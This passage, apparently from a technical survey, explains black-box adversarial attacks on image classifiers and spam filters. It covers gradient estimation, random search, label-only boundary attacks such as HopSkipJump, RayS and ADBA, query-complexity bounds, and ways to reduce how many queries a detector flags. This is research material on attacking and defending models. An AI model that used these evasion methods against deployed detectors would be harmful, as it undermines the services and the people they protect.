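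But the attacker can take more than 10,000 of these rough steps with the queries needed for one exact gradient. The errors differ from one estimate to the next and largely cancel out, while the small correct part recurs. The attack also uses momentum, which helps the correct part accumulate. The attacker doesn't need precise values either, since the fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient's signs.

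Ordinary image files limit how small the test changes can be. ZOO used h = 0.0001 and Ilyas and colleagues used σ = 0.001, but the smallest step in such a file is 1/255, or about 0.004. Rounding would remove most of these test changes, so the laboratory attacks must have passed unrounded numbers to the model. An attacker who can only upload ordinary image files would need larger test changes.

### Attacks with less and less feedback

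Ilyas and colleagues used random directions in all three settings compared earlier: all scores, the top label with its score, and the top label alone. Their attacks on Inception-v3 were targeted and had a budget of 0.05.

When the attacker can see the scores for all classes, the attack uses projected gradient descent with an estimated gradient instead of the exact one. Each estimate takes 50 queries, so the median of 11,550 queries amounts to about 230 steps.

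This fails if the target reveals only its top label and score, because the class the attacker wants is not on display at first. The attacker therefore starts from a picture of that class. To turn a picture of skiers into one that the model labels "dog", for example, the attacker begins with a dog and gradually makes it look like the skiers:

1. Bring every number in the dog picture to within 0.5 of the matching number in the skier picture.
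2. Estimate the gradient of the "dog" score and take a step that raises it.
3. Tighten the limit slightly, by 0.001 at first, as long as "dog" remains the top label. If it doesn't, try a smaller step or loosen the limit again.
4. Repeat until the picture is within 0.05 of the skiers.

Reducing the limit from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes at least 450 rounds, which helps explain why the median number of queries was more than four times as high as when the attacker had all the scores.

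An attacker who sees only the label has to construct a substitute for the score. Ilyas and colleagues added slight random noise to the picture 50 times and counted how often the label was still "dog". Noise changes the label more often when the picture is near the edge of the "dog" region than when it is well inside, so the fraction of "dog" labels rises and falls roughly as a score would. The attacker can then apply the same procedure to this fraction. If the service lists several labels in order, the rank of "dog" gives extra information.

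Each substitute score takes 50 queries instead of one, and the median number of queries rose by about the same factor, to 2.7 million. Later label-only attacks save queries mostly by following the decision boundary directly.

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned a list of labels of varying length, with confidence scores that were apparently not probabilities. Using the method for partial scores, they started from a photograph of a dog and produced a picture that looked like skiers but got "dog" as its top label, at 91%. "Snow" was still on the list at 84%. The attack used a budget of 0.1, twice that of the main experiments. The result shows that the method could work on a real service, but one picture is not enough to judge how often it would.

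Ilyas and colleagues estimated that their method needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. They did not test it directly against ZOO, because ZOO limits the Euclidean norm of the change to the input rather than its max norm.

### Random search

An attacker can also avoid gradients altogether by using *random search*, which tries random changes and keeps only those that lower the margin. The standard example is Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in *Square Attack* (2019). *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) describes how the attacker changes the colour values inside a randomly placed square at each step, using the full budget. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes how the squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so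 the attack makes broad changes first and finer ones later.

In a linear model, the best change under the max norm always moves every number by the full budget, so the attacker can ignore smaller moves. Suppose the attacker may change x and y by at most 0.1 each in the two-input model from before, whose margin is 2x − y. Raising both increases the margin by 0.1. The attacker then tries lowering x instead, which brings the margin to 0.3 below its original value, and keeps that change. Lowering y as well would leave the margin only 0.1 below the original, so the attacker rejects that. After these three queries, the attacker has the best possible change.

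When queries are scarce, Square Attack can beat gradient estimation. An attacker who has 100 queries and uses 50 for each gradient estimate can take only two steps, whereas Square Attack can try 100 changes and keep every improvement. Its large changes also shift the score more than tiny ones do, and rounding does not erase them. The square shape suits convolutional networks, which respond to local patterns. Because the method does not use gradients, it also works on models whose gradients are misleading. On ImageNet, *Square Attack* reports using 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier method.

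When random search rejects a square because it didn't help, it doesn't use that result to choose the next change. This weakness matters most for pictures that need many steps.

Gradient estimation has improved too. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared score-based attacks on ResNet-50 in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark they have since updated, using a max-norm budget of 0.03. Square Attack was the best random-search method, and SignHunter was the best gradient-estimation method. SignHunter estimates only the gradient's signs and tests them in groups. In untargeted attacks with up to 10,000 queries, almost every method had a high success rate, so they differed mainly in how many queries they used.

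### Combining queries with a surrogate

A transfer attack that fails may still have brought the input closer to the target's decision boundary. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) used these failed attempts as starting points for query-based attacks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this reduced the average number of queries against normally trained models by more than 75%. On ImageNet, where the goal was a particular wrong class, transfer alone succeeded only 3.4% of the time, even with several surrogates, while the combined attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

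They also tested whether the surrogate's gradient could guide the queries, and found no evidence that it could. The gradients of the surrogate and the target were almost perpendicular, with a cosine close to zero.

Later results were more favourable. Cheng and colleagues had already proposed a method, now known as PRGF, that mixes the surrogate's gradient into each random direction:

d = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · w

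Here v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and w is a random unit vector perpendicular to it. The attacker ignores the surrogate when λ is 0 and tests only the surrogate's direction when λ is 1. The attacker then uses the target's scores to measure how useful each direction is, so a poor surrogate wastes queries but doesn't determine whether the attack succeeds. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, PRGF was one of the two best score-based attacks.

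The two findings are compatible, because a cosine close to zero can still be useful. Suppose the surrogate's gradient, which takes no queries to the target to compute, had a cosine of 0.05 with the target's. By the formula above, an attacker using only random directions on a 299-by-299 picture would need about 670 of them, or 1,340 queries, to get an equally good estimate. This may also be why transfer attacks can work even though the gradients of separate models are only slightly aligned.

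Other attacks learn from surrogates what successful changes tend to look like. CGAttack models the range of changes likely to work on a given picture, then adjusts part of that model using the target's responses. MCG trains a generator on several surrogates to adapt quickly to a new target. Zheng and colleagues ranked MCG first overall, just ahead of PRGF. But these attacks had little advantage when the allowed change was very small. At a limit of 1/255, MCG and Square Attack both succeeded only 31% of the time.

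### Query counts in recent comparisons

Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, introduced RIBA, an attack that tries to learn more from each query. For each picture, it uses past queries to train a very small network from scratch. This network, the critic, is in effect a crude surrogate for the target. It predicts how well a change to the picture will work, so RIBA can improve its next attempt without querying the target.

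The table gives the median number of queries for successful untargeted attacks, with success rates in brackets. Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries. SimBA is a simpler form of random search that picks one direction at a time from a fixed set and adds it to or subtracts it from the input.

| Target and max-norm budget | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 116 (99.8%) | 67 (100%) | 50 (100%) |
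| Inception-v3 on ImageNet, 0.05 | 1,021 (84.8%) | 31 (99.6%) | 66 (99.2%) |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, 0.05 | 690 (80.4%) | 102 (99.9%) | 79 (100%) |

Square Attack's median number of queries was more than three times as high on the vision transformer as on Inception-v3. Krone and colleagues attribute this to its starting pattern, which its designers chose for convolutional networks. RIBA had a lower median than Square Attack on the transformer but a higher average, 311 queries compared with 204, because it needed many more queries for some pictures.

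A median can hide large differences between pictures. For the hardest 5% of pictures for each attack on Inception-v3, the median was 2,442 queries for Square Attack and 1,484 for RIBA. Zheng and colleagues found that some pictures are hard for every method and that these tend to lie far from the decision boundary.

Using logarithms made a large difference here too. Without them, RIBA's average on CIFAR-10 rose from 107 queries to 579.

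On a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist adversarial examples, RIBA succeeded on only 18% of 100 pictures with a perturbation limit of 8/255. White-box projected gradient descent did no better, so the lack of gradients apparently did not limit RIBA's success on that model.

In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) set a much stricter limit of 100 queries per picture. All the attacks were untargeted and used ImageNet-style pictures. MCG succeeded 82.6% of the time on ResNet-50, and its successful attacks took 4.2 queries on average. It did much worse on two newer designs, succeeding 49.4% of the time on the convolutional network ConvNeXt and 23.8% on the transformer Swin.

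This is probably because MCG had learned changes that suit older convolutional networks. The pictures it made while attacking Swin fooled ResNet-50 37.7% of the time, more often than they fooled Swin. MCG also needs a lot of computation that its low query counts don't include. Preparing MCG took more than 19 hours, and each picture then took about 17 minutes.

Song and colleagues' own attack uses the target's scores to guide an image editor that changes the background, weather, materials or colours. It succeeded 94.1% of the time on ResNet-50, with an average of 9.1 queries, and 89.3% of the time on Swin, with an average of 12.8. These figures are not directly comparable with the others because the attack has no limit on how much it can change the pixels.

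Comparing Square Attack's median of 31 queries with the 11,550 that Ilyas and colleagues reported would also be misleading. Both attacked Inception-v3 with a budget of 0.05, but Square Attack needed only some wrong answer, while Ilyas and colleagues needed a particular one. Such targeted attacks still take many queries. Zheng and colleagues had to allow 100,000 queries in their targeted tests on ResNet-50, with a budget of 0.03, because most attacks would not have produced a single adversarial example within 10,000. When they ran targeted attacks on versions of ResNet-50 with various defences, the number of queries ranged from a few thousand for some methods to between 30,000 and 40,000 for others.

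## How can an attack work from labels alone?

When a target returns only a label, the quantity the attacker wants to lower becomes a step function, which is flat everywhere except at the decision boundary (Cheng, Le and colleagues, *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, 2018). Small changes to an input are therefore informative only near the boundary, and the attacker can't measure a slope at the original input. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) still gives this as the reason label-only attacks are difficult.

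Most label-only attacks therefore start from an input that already gets the wrong label, as in the image-filter example, and move it towards the original until it is within the perturbation budget. An untargeted attack can start from random noise or a blend of noise and the original, while a targeted attack usually starts from a picture of the class the attacker wants.

### Finding the boundary on a line

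Suppose the original input is at 0 on a line of length 1, the misclassified starting point is at 1, and the decision boundary is at 0.3. The attacker first queries the midpoint, 0.5. The label there is wrong, so the boundary lies between 0 and 0.5. The next query, at 0.25, returns the correct label, so the boundary lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1024.

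This procedure, called *binary search*, gives the attacker a point on the boundary, but usually one still far from the original. To get closer, the attacker needs a better direction, and label-only attacks differ mainly in how they look for one.

### A random walk along the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced Boundary Attack, the first label-only attack to work on large image networks. At each step, it moves the picture a little in a random direction without changing its distance from the original, then slightly towards the original. It keeps the new picture if the label is still wrong and otherwise goes back to the previous one.

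Each query shows only whether one random move leaves the input misclassified. The attack also tracks how often its sideways moves succeed. Close to the boundary, a small enough patch of it looks flat, so about half of all random moves should land on each side. If far fewer than half succeed, the moves are too large for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them.

Boundary Attack is simple but slow. On the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, it averaged about 1.2 million queries before it stopped improving. Brendel and colleagues reported that its final changes to the images were about as small as those of the best white-box attacks. Cheng and colleagues objected that Brendel's team had run one of those white-box attacks with a single, untuned setting. In their own test, the tuned version needed changes only about half as large as those Boundary Attack had reached after 260,797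 queries.

An attacker may not need the smallest possible change, though. In one targeted example, the attack started with an image of a Dalmatian and altered it to look more like a photograph of a tiger cat. After around 10,000 queries, people could clearly see a cat, with no trace of the dog, but the model still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the name of the top result. Most of the successful changes to the images were much larger than on the ImageNet models, and some left slightly visible noise. The published examples show that the attack could work on a commercial service, but there are too few to tell how often.

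### Using distance as a score

Cheng, Le and colleagues found a quantity that changes gradually even when the label does not. Their attack, OPT, looks outward from the original x in a direction θ and measures how far away the boundary is:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λ · θ/‖θ‖) ≠ y

Here f gives the model's label and y is the correct one. A small change in the direction θ usually changes the distance g only slightly, so the attacker can treat g as a score and lower it with the random-direction method described earlier. From each query, the attacker learns whether the boundary in one direction is nearer or farther than the point tested.

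OPT needs many queries because each value of g requires a binary search, often tens of queries, and each gradient estimate compares 20 random directions. On ResNet-50, it reached an average Euclidean distance of 4.7 after about 127,000 queries, compared with 6.0 for Boundary Attack after about 123,000. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than Boundary Attack at about 140,000 queries.

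*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) removed most of the binary searches. To compare a new direction with the current one, it tests one point in the new direction, at the current boundary distance. If the label is wrong there, the new direction reaches the boundary sooner. The query shows whether the distance went up or down, but not by how much. Sign-OPT adds up 200 random directions, each with a plus or minus sign according to the query result, and uses the total as its gradient estimate.

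The table shows success rates for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet pictures. The Euclidean limit of 3.0 allows each value to change by about two steps on the 0–255 scale if the change is spread evenly over a 224-by-224 picture.

| Attack | Within 30,000 queries | Within 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 16.6% | 41.6% |
| OPT | 14.0% | 34.0% |
| Sign-OPT | 50.0% | 90.0% |

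OPT succeeded less often than the random walk here, so treating distance as a score did not by itself make the attack efficient. The large gain came from replacing a binary search with a single query.

### Estimating a direction from yes-or-no answers

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimated the direction at the boundary itself. HopSkipJump repeats three steps:

1. Use binary search to move the current picture to the boundary.
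2. Make many small random changes to it and query each result, to estimate which direction leads most directly into the region with the wrong label.
3. Step in that direction, then use binary search to return to the boundary closer to the original.

For the second step, the attack uses B random directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1:

estimated direction = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

Here x is the current picture on the boundary, δ is a small step size, and φ is +1 if the altered picture gets the wrong label and −1 if it gets the correct one. Each query shows which side of the boundary a nearby point is on. Boundary Attack discards a failed move, but HopSkipJump uses it, because the opposite direction is probably better.

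Suppose an input consists of two numbers and the true direction is (2, −1). A small step along (1, 0) gets the wrong label and counts as +1. A small step along (0, 1) gets the correct label and counts as −1. Together they give (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), whose cosine with the true direction is

[2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)] / (√5 × √2) = 3/√10 ≈ 0.95

The attacker learns the sign of each entry from the answers, but not that the first is twice as large as the second. Testing more directions helps recover the sizes. If the attacker also tests steps of length 1 along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), both get the wrong label, and adding them to the earlier estimate gives about (2.41, −1). This raises the cosine to 0.997.

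An attacker at the boundary loses surprisingly little information by seeing only labels. For a flat boundary in D dimensions and a much smaller number n of random directions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is typically about 0.8 × √(n/D), only a fifth lower than with exact scores. The main disadvantage of having only labels is that the attacker must keep returning to the boundary, because farther away nearly all the small changes get the same label and the estimate is useless.

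Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested the attack on 100 ImageNet pictures, again with ResNet-50 as the target. The table gives the median size of the change under the max norm, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Goal | After 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| A chosen wrong class | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

On CIFAR-10, about 70% of untargeted attacks had a perturbation within 8/255 in the maximum norm after 1,000 queries. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match this, although it was designed for the Euclidean norm.

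### Searching over sign patterns

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) uses the same max-norm shortcut as Square Attack. Every number in the picture moves by the same amount, so the attacker only has to choose whether each one goes up or down. RayS starts with all pluses and flips the signs one block at a time, beginning with the whole picture and moving on to halves, quarters and smaller pieces. It keeps a flip if the boundary is closer to the original picture in the new direction.

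RayS can often reject a flip with one query. It tests the new pattern at the shortest boundary distance found so far. If the model still labels the input correctly there, RayS assumes that the new pattern is no better and moves on. Otherwise, it runs a binary search to find the new distance.

In the earlier two-input model, the margin is 2x − y and the attacker starts at x = 1, y = 1. Lowering both inputs by r gives a margin of 1 − r, so the boundary is at r = 1. RayS then tries raising x and lowering y. At r = 1 the margin is 4, so the label is unchanged and one query rules this direction out. Lowering x and raising y by 1 gives a margin of −2, so the label changes, and binary search then finds the boundary at r = 1/3.

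RayS works without estimating gradients or choosing a step size. Chen and Gu also used it to test models that might only appear robust to attack. On some of them, it reduced accuracy by up to 28 percentage points more than white-box projected gradient descent did.

### Comparing patterns without locating the boundary

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) eliminated the remaining binary searches. It flips different blocks to make two new sign patterns and tests both at the same distance. If only one gets the wrong label, that pattern has the nearer boundary. If both get the wrong label, ADBA tries a shorter distance. If both get the correct label, it tries a longer one, except on the first test, where two correct labels mean that neither pattern beats the current best.

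The best test distance is the median of the likely boundary distances. Each pattern then has a one-half chance of getting the wrong label. If the two are independent, the chance that they differ is

½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½

Separating them therefore takes two rounds on average, or four queries at two per round. Finding one boundary distance to within about 0.001 by binary search takes ten queries. The independence assumption is only approximate, but the measured averages were close to the prediction, at 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison.

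The table gives results for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures per model, with a max-norm budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Median query counts are in brackets. The ADBA figures are for the version that uses the median distance.

| Target | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 42.5% (1,765) | 29.5% (324) | 100% (295) | 100% (115) |
| ResNet-50 | 22.5% (1,727) | 12.7% (401) | 98.8% (721) | 99.5% (273) |
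| Vision transformer ViT-B/32 | 30.8% (1,969) | 18.8% (422) | 98.8% (414) | 99.7% (188) |

ADBA and RayS both nearly always succeed, so ADBA's advantage is mainly that it needs fewer queries. Across all six models in the study, it reduced the average number of queries by 37% to 58%.

The figures for HopSkipJump are harder to believe. Its designers reported a median change of 0.017 on ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of their attacks were well within a budget of 0.05. Wang, Zuo and colleagues report a success rate of 12.7% with twice as many queries. They may have run the version designed for the Euclidean norm, which can make large changes to a few values. RayS and ADBA suit the max norm well, but the table probably exaggerates their lead.

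Hiding the scores now gives much less protection against untargeted attacks than older results suggested. On Inception-v3, with the same budget and query limit, ADBA needed a median of 148 queries, while Krone and colleagues measured a median of 31 for the score-based Square Attack. The studies used different images, so the ratio of about five is rough. The 200-fold increase that Ilyas and colleagues found was for targeted attacks.

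### Why targeted attacks remain harder

A targeted attack must make the model predict one particular class, and most directions from the original image never reach that class. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a sign pattern reached a randomly chosen target class at any of 200 distances, comparing patterns based on a picture from the target class with patterns based on a picture from some other class.

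| Dataset | Picture from another class | Picture from the target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.5% | 10.1% |

Even a picture from the right class often fails because the pattern records only whether each number should go up or down, so moving every number by the same amount doesn't recreate the picture. HopSkipJump avoids this problem by starting from the target-class picture itself, but that picture is usually far from the original. The HopSkipJump paper warns that an arbitrary starting picture can also leave the attack stuck in a poor solution.

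GuidedRay, published in September 2026, uses queries to find a better starting pattern. It rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to copies of a picture of the target class, then converts each copy into a sign pattern and tests it at one distance. If the query returns the target class, the pattern works, and the attack continues from it with RayS's block flips. Otherwise, GuidedRay discards the pattern, even though it might have worked at another distance.

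The variety matters because similar patterns tend to fail together. On ImageNet, RayS never found a pattern that reached the target class within 10,000 queries. GuidedRay found one in 42% of attempts when given one picture of the target class, and in 75% when given ten.

The next table gives success rates for complete targeted attacks within 5,000 queries. Every method except RayS uses one target-class picture. BounceAttack, a 2024 method, uses the geometry of the boundary to speed up the search.

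| Target and max-norm budget | HopSkipJump | BounceAttack | RayS | GuidedRay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 51.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 81.0% |
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, 0.03 | 16.6% | 26.1% | 3.0% | 30.4% |
| DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, 0.2 | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0% | 40.2% |

GuidedRay's lead over other methods is largest when few queries are allowed. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 14.4% of the time within 500 queries, compared with 5.2% for the next best method. GuidedRay also improves with more pictures of the target class. With 30 pictures, its success rate on ImageNet within 5,000 queries rose to 77.4%.

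However, the ImageNet budget is very large. It allows each colour value to change by 51 steps out of 255, about three times the 16/255 used in the transfer attacks on commercial models. In untargeted attacks on the same network, GuidedRay succeeded 93.9% of the time with a budget of only 0.03, and RayS succeeded 93.4% of the time. The targeted attack with one picture succeeded less than half as often, even with nearly seven times the budget. Better starting directions have narrowed the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks, but it is still wide.

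### Random answers and irregular boundaries

Binary search relies on every answer being accurate. Suppose the boundary is at 0.3 and the first query, at 0.5, mistakenly returns the correct label. The search then looks only between 0.5 and 1, and it will settle on 0.5 even if every later answer is accurate. Models that add randomness to their inputs or calculations can cause such errors, especially close to the boundary, where label-only attacks send most of their queries.

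HopSkipJump's direction estimate is less fragile because it averages many answers. If each answer is independently wrong with probability q, the useful part of the average is multiplied by 1 − 2q. The attacker then needs about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many queries for an equally good estimate, or four times as many if a quarter of the answers are wrong.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested HopSkipJump on MNIST against a randomised defence that classified random points around each input and returned the most common label. The attack became unstable because its binary search could not locate the boundary precisely, so they made the search stop earlier. With that change and 2,000 queries, the attack succeeded 82% of the time within a max-norm distance of 0.3. The randomness slowed the attack, but with 10,000 to 50,000 queries HopSkipJump did about as well as a white-box attack tailored to the defence.

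An irregular boundary causes different problems. A line from the original may cross the boundary several times, and binary search finds only one crossing, which may not be the nearest. OPT reduces this risk at the start by testing points at regular intervals outward from the original, which takes extra queries. RayS's quick check can also go wrong, because a pattern may get the wrong label at a short distance and the correct label again farther out. HopSkipJump's direction estimate relies on the boundary being nearly flat around the current picture, so sharp bends make the estimate less accurate.

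These irregularities do not necessarily protect a model. Cheng, Le and colleagues attacked gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many simple threshold rules. The scores of these models change in jumps, so even an attacker with full access has no useful gradient to follow. But in the examples the researchers plotted, the distance to the boundary still changed continuously with direction. On HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, OPT reduced the average Euclidean change to the input from 0.35 after about 4,200 queries to 0.17 after about 29,600.

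All of these attacks need to query points near the boundary, so Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that limiting such queries, or answering "unknown" when the model is unsure, could make the attacks less effective.

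## How many queries does an attack need, and what do they cost?

The query counts in the last two sections come from testing particular attacks on particular models. Researchers have also tried to prove how many queries an attacker needs in general. Some have looked for methods that always succeed within a certain number of queries, and others have tried to show that no method can succeed with fewer.

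### The evasion problem

Lowd and Meek defined the problem that much of this theory addresses. The attacker has an ideal input, such as the spam message that sells best, but the filter blocks it. The attacker also has one input that the filter accepts, and can query the filter with any others. Each change to the ideal input makes it less useful to the attacker, which gives it a *modification cost*:

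a(x) = Σ cᵢ · |xᵢ − x*ᵢ|

Here x* is the ideal input, xᵢ is the value of the i-th feature, and cᵢ is how much the attacker minds changing that feature. Removing a product's name, for example, would hurt a spammer more than removing most other words. The attacker wants an accepted input whose modification cost is within a set factor of the lowest possible. A method counts as efficient if the number of queries it needs grows polynomially with the number of features n, for example as n², rather than exponentially, as 2ⁿ.

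For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek found an efficient method for evading the classifier at a cost as close to the minimum as the attacker likes. The attacker measures how far each feature must move to change the label, and infers the features' relative weights from these distances. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

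Features that are either present or absent, such as words, are harder to handle. Even deciding whether one feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. However, Lowd and Meek proved that when all changes count equally, an attacker can efficiently evade the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without learning all the weights.

They tested this method on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the attacker could change 1,000 common words, the attack took a median of 25,000 queries against one filter and 10,000 against the other. With 23,000 words, the medians were 261,000 and 119,000, and the longest run took about 6.5 million queries. The median cost of the resulting messages was at most 17% above the lowest possible. These figures exclude the 16% of runs on one filter and 28% on the other in which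 the attack never found a word that changed the label.

### Detectors with a convex region

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended these results from linear classifiers to any detector whose flagged region or accepted region is *convex*. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a disc is convex but a ring is not. One such detector accepts everything within a certain distance of typical data.

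Suppose the flagged region is convex and there are two features, and changing either one costs 1 per unit. The inputs that cost at most c form a diamond around the attacker's ideal input, with corners c units away along each axis. The attacker queries the four corners. If the detector flags them all, it must also flag everything between them, because the region is convex, so every evasion costs more than c. If it accepts one, the attacker has an evasion that costs c. Either result narrows the range that contains the minimum evasion cost, and the attacker can then try a new value of c.

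With D features, the diamond has 2 × D corners. Suppose the input has 3,072 features, like a CIFAR image, and the attacker knows the lowest cost only to within a factor of 1,000. Getting within 10% of it takes seven rounds and at most 43,008 queries. A refined version needs fewer, but no method can guarantee success with fewer than D queries.

If the accepted region is the convex one, the number of queries Nelson and colleagues' method needs grows roughly as D⁵, where D is the number of features. A method with polynomial growth counts as efficient in theory, but it can still be useless in practice, since D⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁷ for 3,072 features.

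The measure of size also matters. Under the Euclidean norm, the diamond becomes a sphere, which has no corners to check. For a convex flagged region, Nelson and colleagues proved that guaranteeing an evasion within a factor k of the lowest cost can require at least

[k² / (k² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

queries. For k = 2 and 3,072 features, that is more than 10¹⁹¹. Real attacks under the Euclidean norm can succeed with far fewer because they don't guarantee a near-minimal change for every possible convex region. They only have to get within a budget, and the boundaries they meet are often fairly regular.

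Both sets of results assume that the attacker knows which features the detector uses and can query any combination of them. They also assume that the detector stays fixed and gives consistent answers. Nelson and colleagues note that in practice a query must be an actual object, such as an email, and that it is generally hard to construct one with chosen feature values.

### More possible boundaries, more queries

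In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) looked for the minimum number of queries that any attacker would need. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct answers and the learning algorithm, but not the training data or any random choices made in training. Given what the attacker knows, the target could be any of many different classifiers.

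After the queries, the attacker must commit to a plan for changing every possible input. The plan succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge could cause within the same perturbation budget.

The proof relies on counting. There are at most 2^q possible sets of answers to q yes-or-no queries, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different plans. If each plan works on at most a fraction s of the possible classifiers, all the plans together work on at most 2^q · s of them. To succeed with probability p, the attacker therefore needs

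q ≥ log₂(p / s)

If no plan works on more than one in a million of the possible classifiers, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries. The more the possible decision boundaries vary, the smaller the share of classifiers on which even the best plan works, and the more queries the attacker needs. Głuch and Urbanke call this variety the entropy of the decision boundaries.

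They applied the idea to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. On a simple two-dimensional task, the number of queries needed to come close enough to the full-knowledge error rate grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples, because the boundary in one place reveals little about the boundary elsewhere. If the boundary were a straight line, two binary searches would locate it approximately.

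Neither approach can predict how many queries a large neural network would withstand. The regions such a network assigns to its classes are not generally convex, so Nelson and colleagues' guarantees do not apply. Głuch and Urbanke's formula is more general, but using it requires knowing how the boundary would vary across all the networks that training could have produced. Głuch and Urbanke describe the link between the number of parameters and the number of queries as ongoing work. Their attacker also uses one set of queries to attack many inputs, whereas the attacks in the last two sections query the target separately for each picture.

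Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) showed in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* that for some simple families of classifiers, no fixed number of queries is enough to certify a model's robustness.

### The price of a flagged query

Even an exact query count would not show what an attack costs, because a blocked upload can cost the attacker much more than an accepted one. Debenedetti and colleagues, in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed this formula:

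cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here Q_total is the number of queries and Q_flagged is the number the detector flags. The base cost c₀ includes items such as bandwidth and fees, and c_flagged is the extra penalty for a flag, such as losing an account.

They measured both counts for untargeted label-only attacks on the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50. ImageNet has no forbidden class, so they counted a query as flagged if the model still gave the picture its original label. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach a median change of 10 under the Euclidean norm or 8/255 under the max norm. The last column uses invented prices of 0.1 cent per query and $1 per flag.

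| Norm | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost at the invented prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) | $4,985 |
| Euclidean | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) | $3,848 |
| Euclidean | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) | $1,531 |
| Euclidean | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) | $955 |
| Max | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) | $1,793 |
| Max | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) | $244 |

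For HopSkipJump under the max norm, the queries cost $3.59 and the flags cost $1,789. For RayS, the queries cost $0.33 and the flags cost $244. RayS is cheaper even though the model flags a larger share of RayS's queries, because RayS makes far fewer queries.

About half or more of every attack's queries were flagged, which is hard to avoid when an attack probes both sides of a boundary.

Score-based attacks would do even worse by this measure. They usually start from the original input, so nearly every query is flagged until the attack succeeds. A pure transfer attack can be flagged only on its final attempt, but training a surrogate on the target's outputs would require some flagged queries.

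### Trading flags for extra queries

An attack can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more of its queries on the accepted side of the boundary. Each query then gives less information on average, so the attack needs more of them. Debenedetti and colleagues modified four existing attacks this way and reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3.

RayS benefited from trading more unflagged queries for fewer flagged ones. On three image-classification tasks, the modified version needed 103 to 181 flagged queries to reach a perturbation of 8/255, less than half as many as the original, but made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries. At the invented prices, the ImageNet attack would cost about $103 instead of $244. A compromise version cut flagged queries by a factor of nearly 1.8 and unflagged ones by 8%, so it would cost less than the original at any prices.

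Under the Euclidean norm, the modified attacks needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries as the originals. OPT had been the least efficient attack in the table, but modifying it cut its flagged queries from 4,975 to 686, fewer than the original HopSkipJump needed. It also made more than 1.6 million unflagged queries. The modified HopSkipJump made about 610 flagged queries, down from 953, and about 1.1 million unflagged ones. At the invented prices, the modification would raise HopSkipJump's cost from $955 to about $1,750. It would save money only if a flag cost more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary query.

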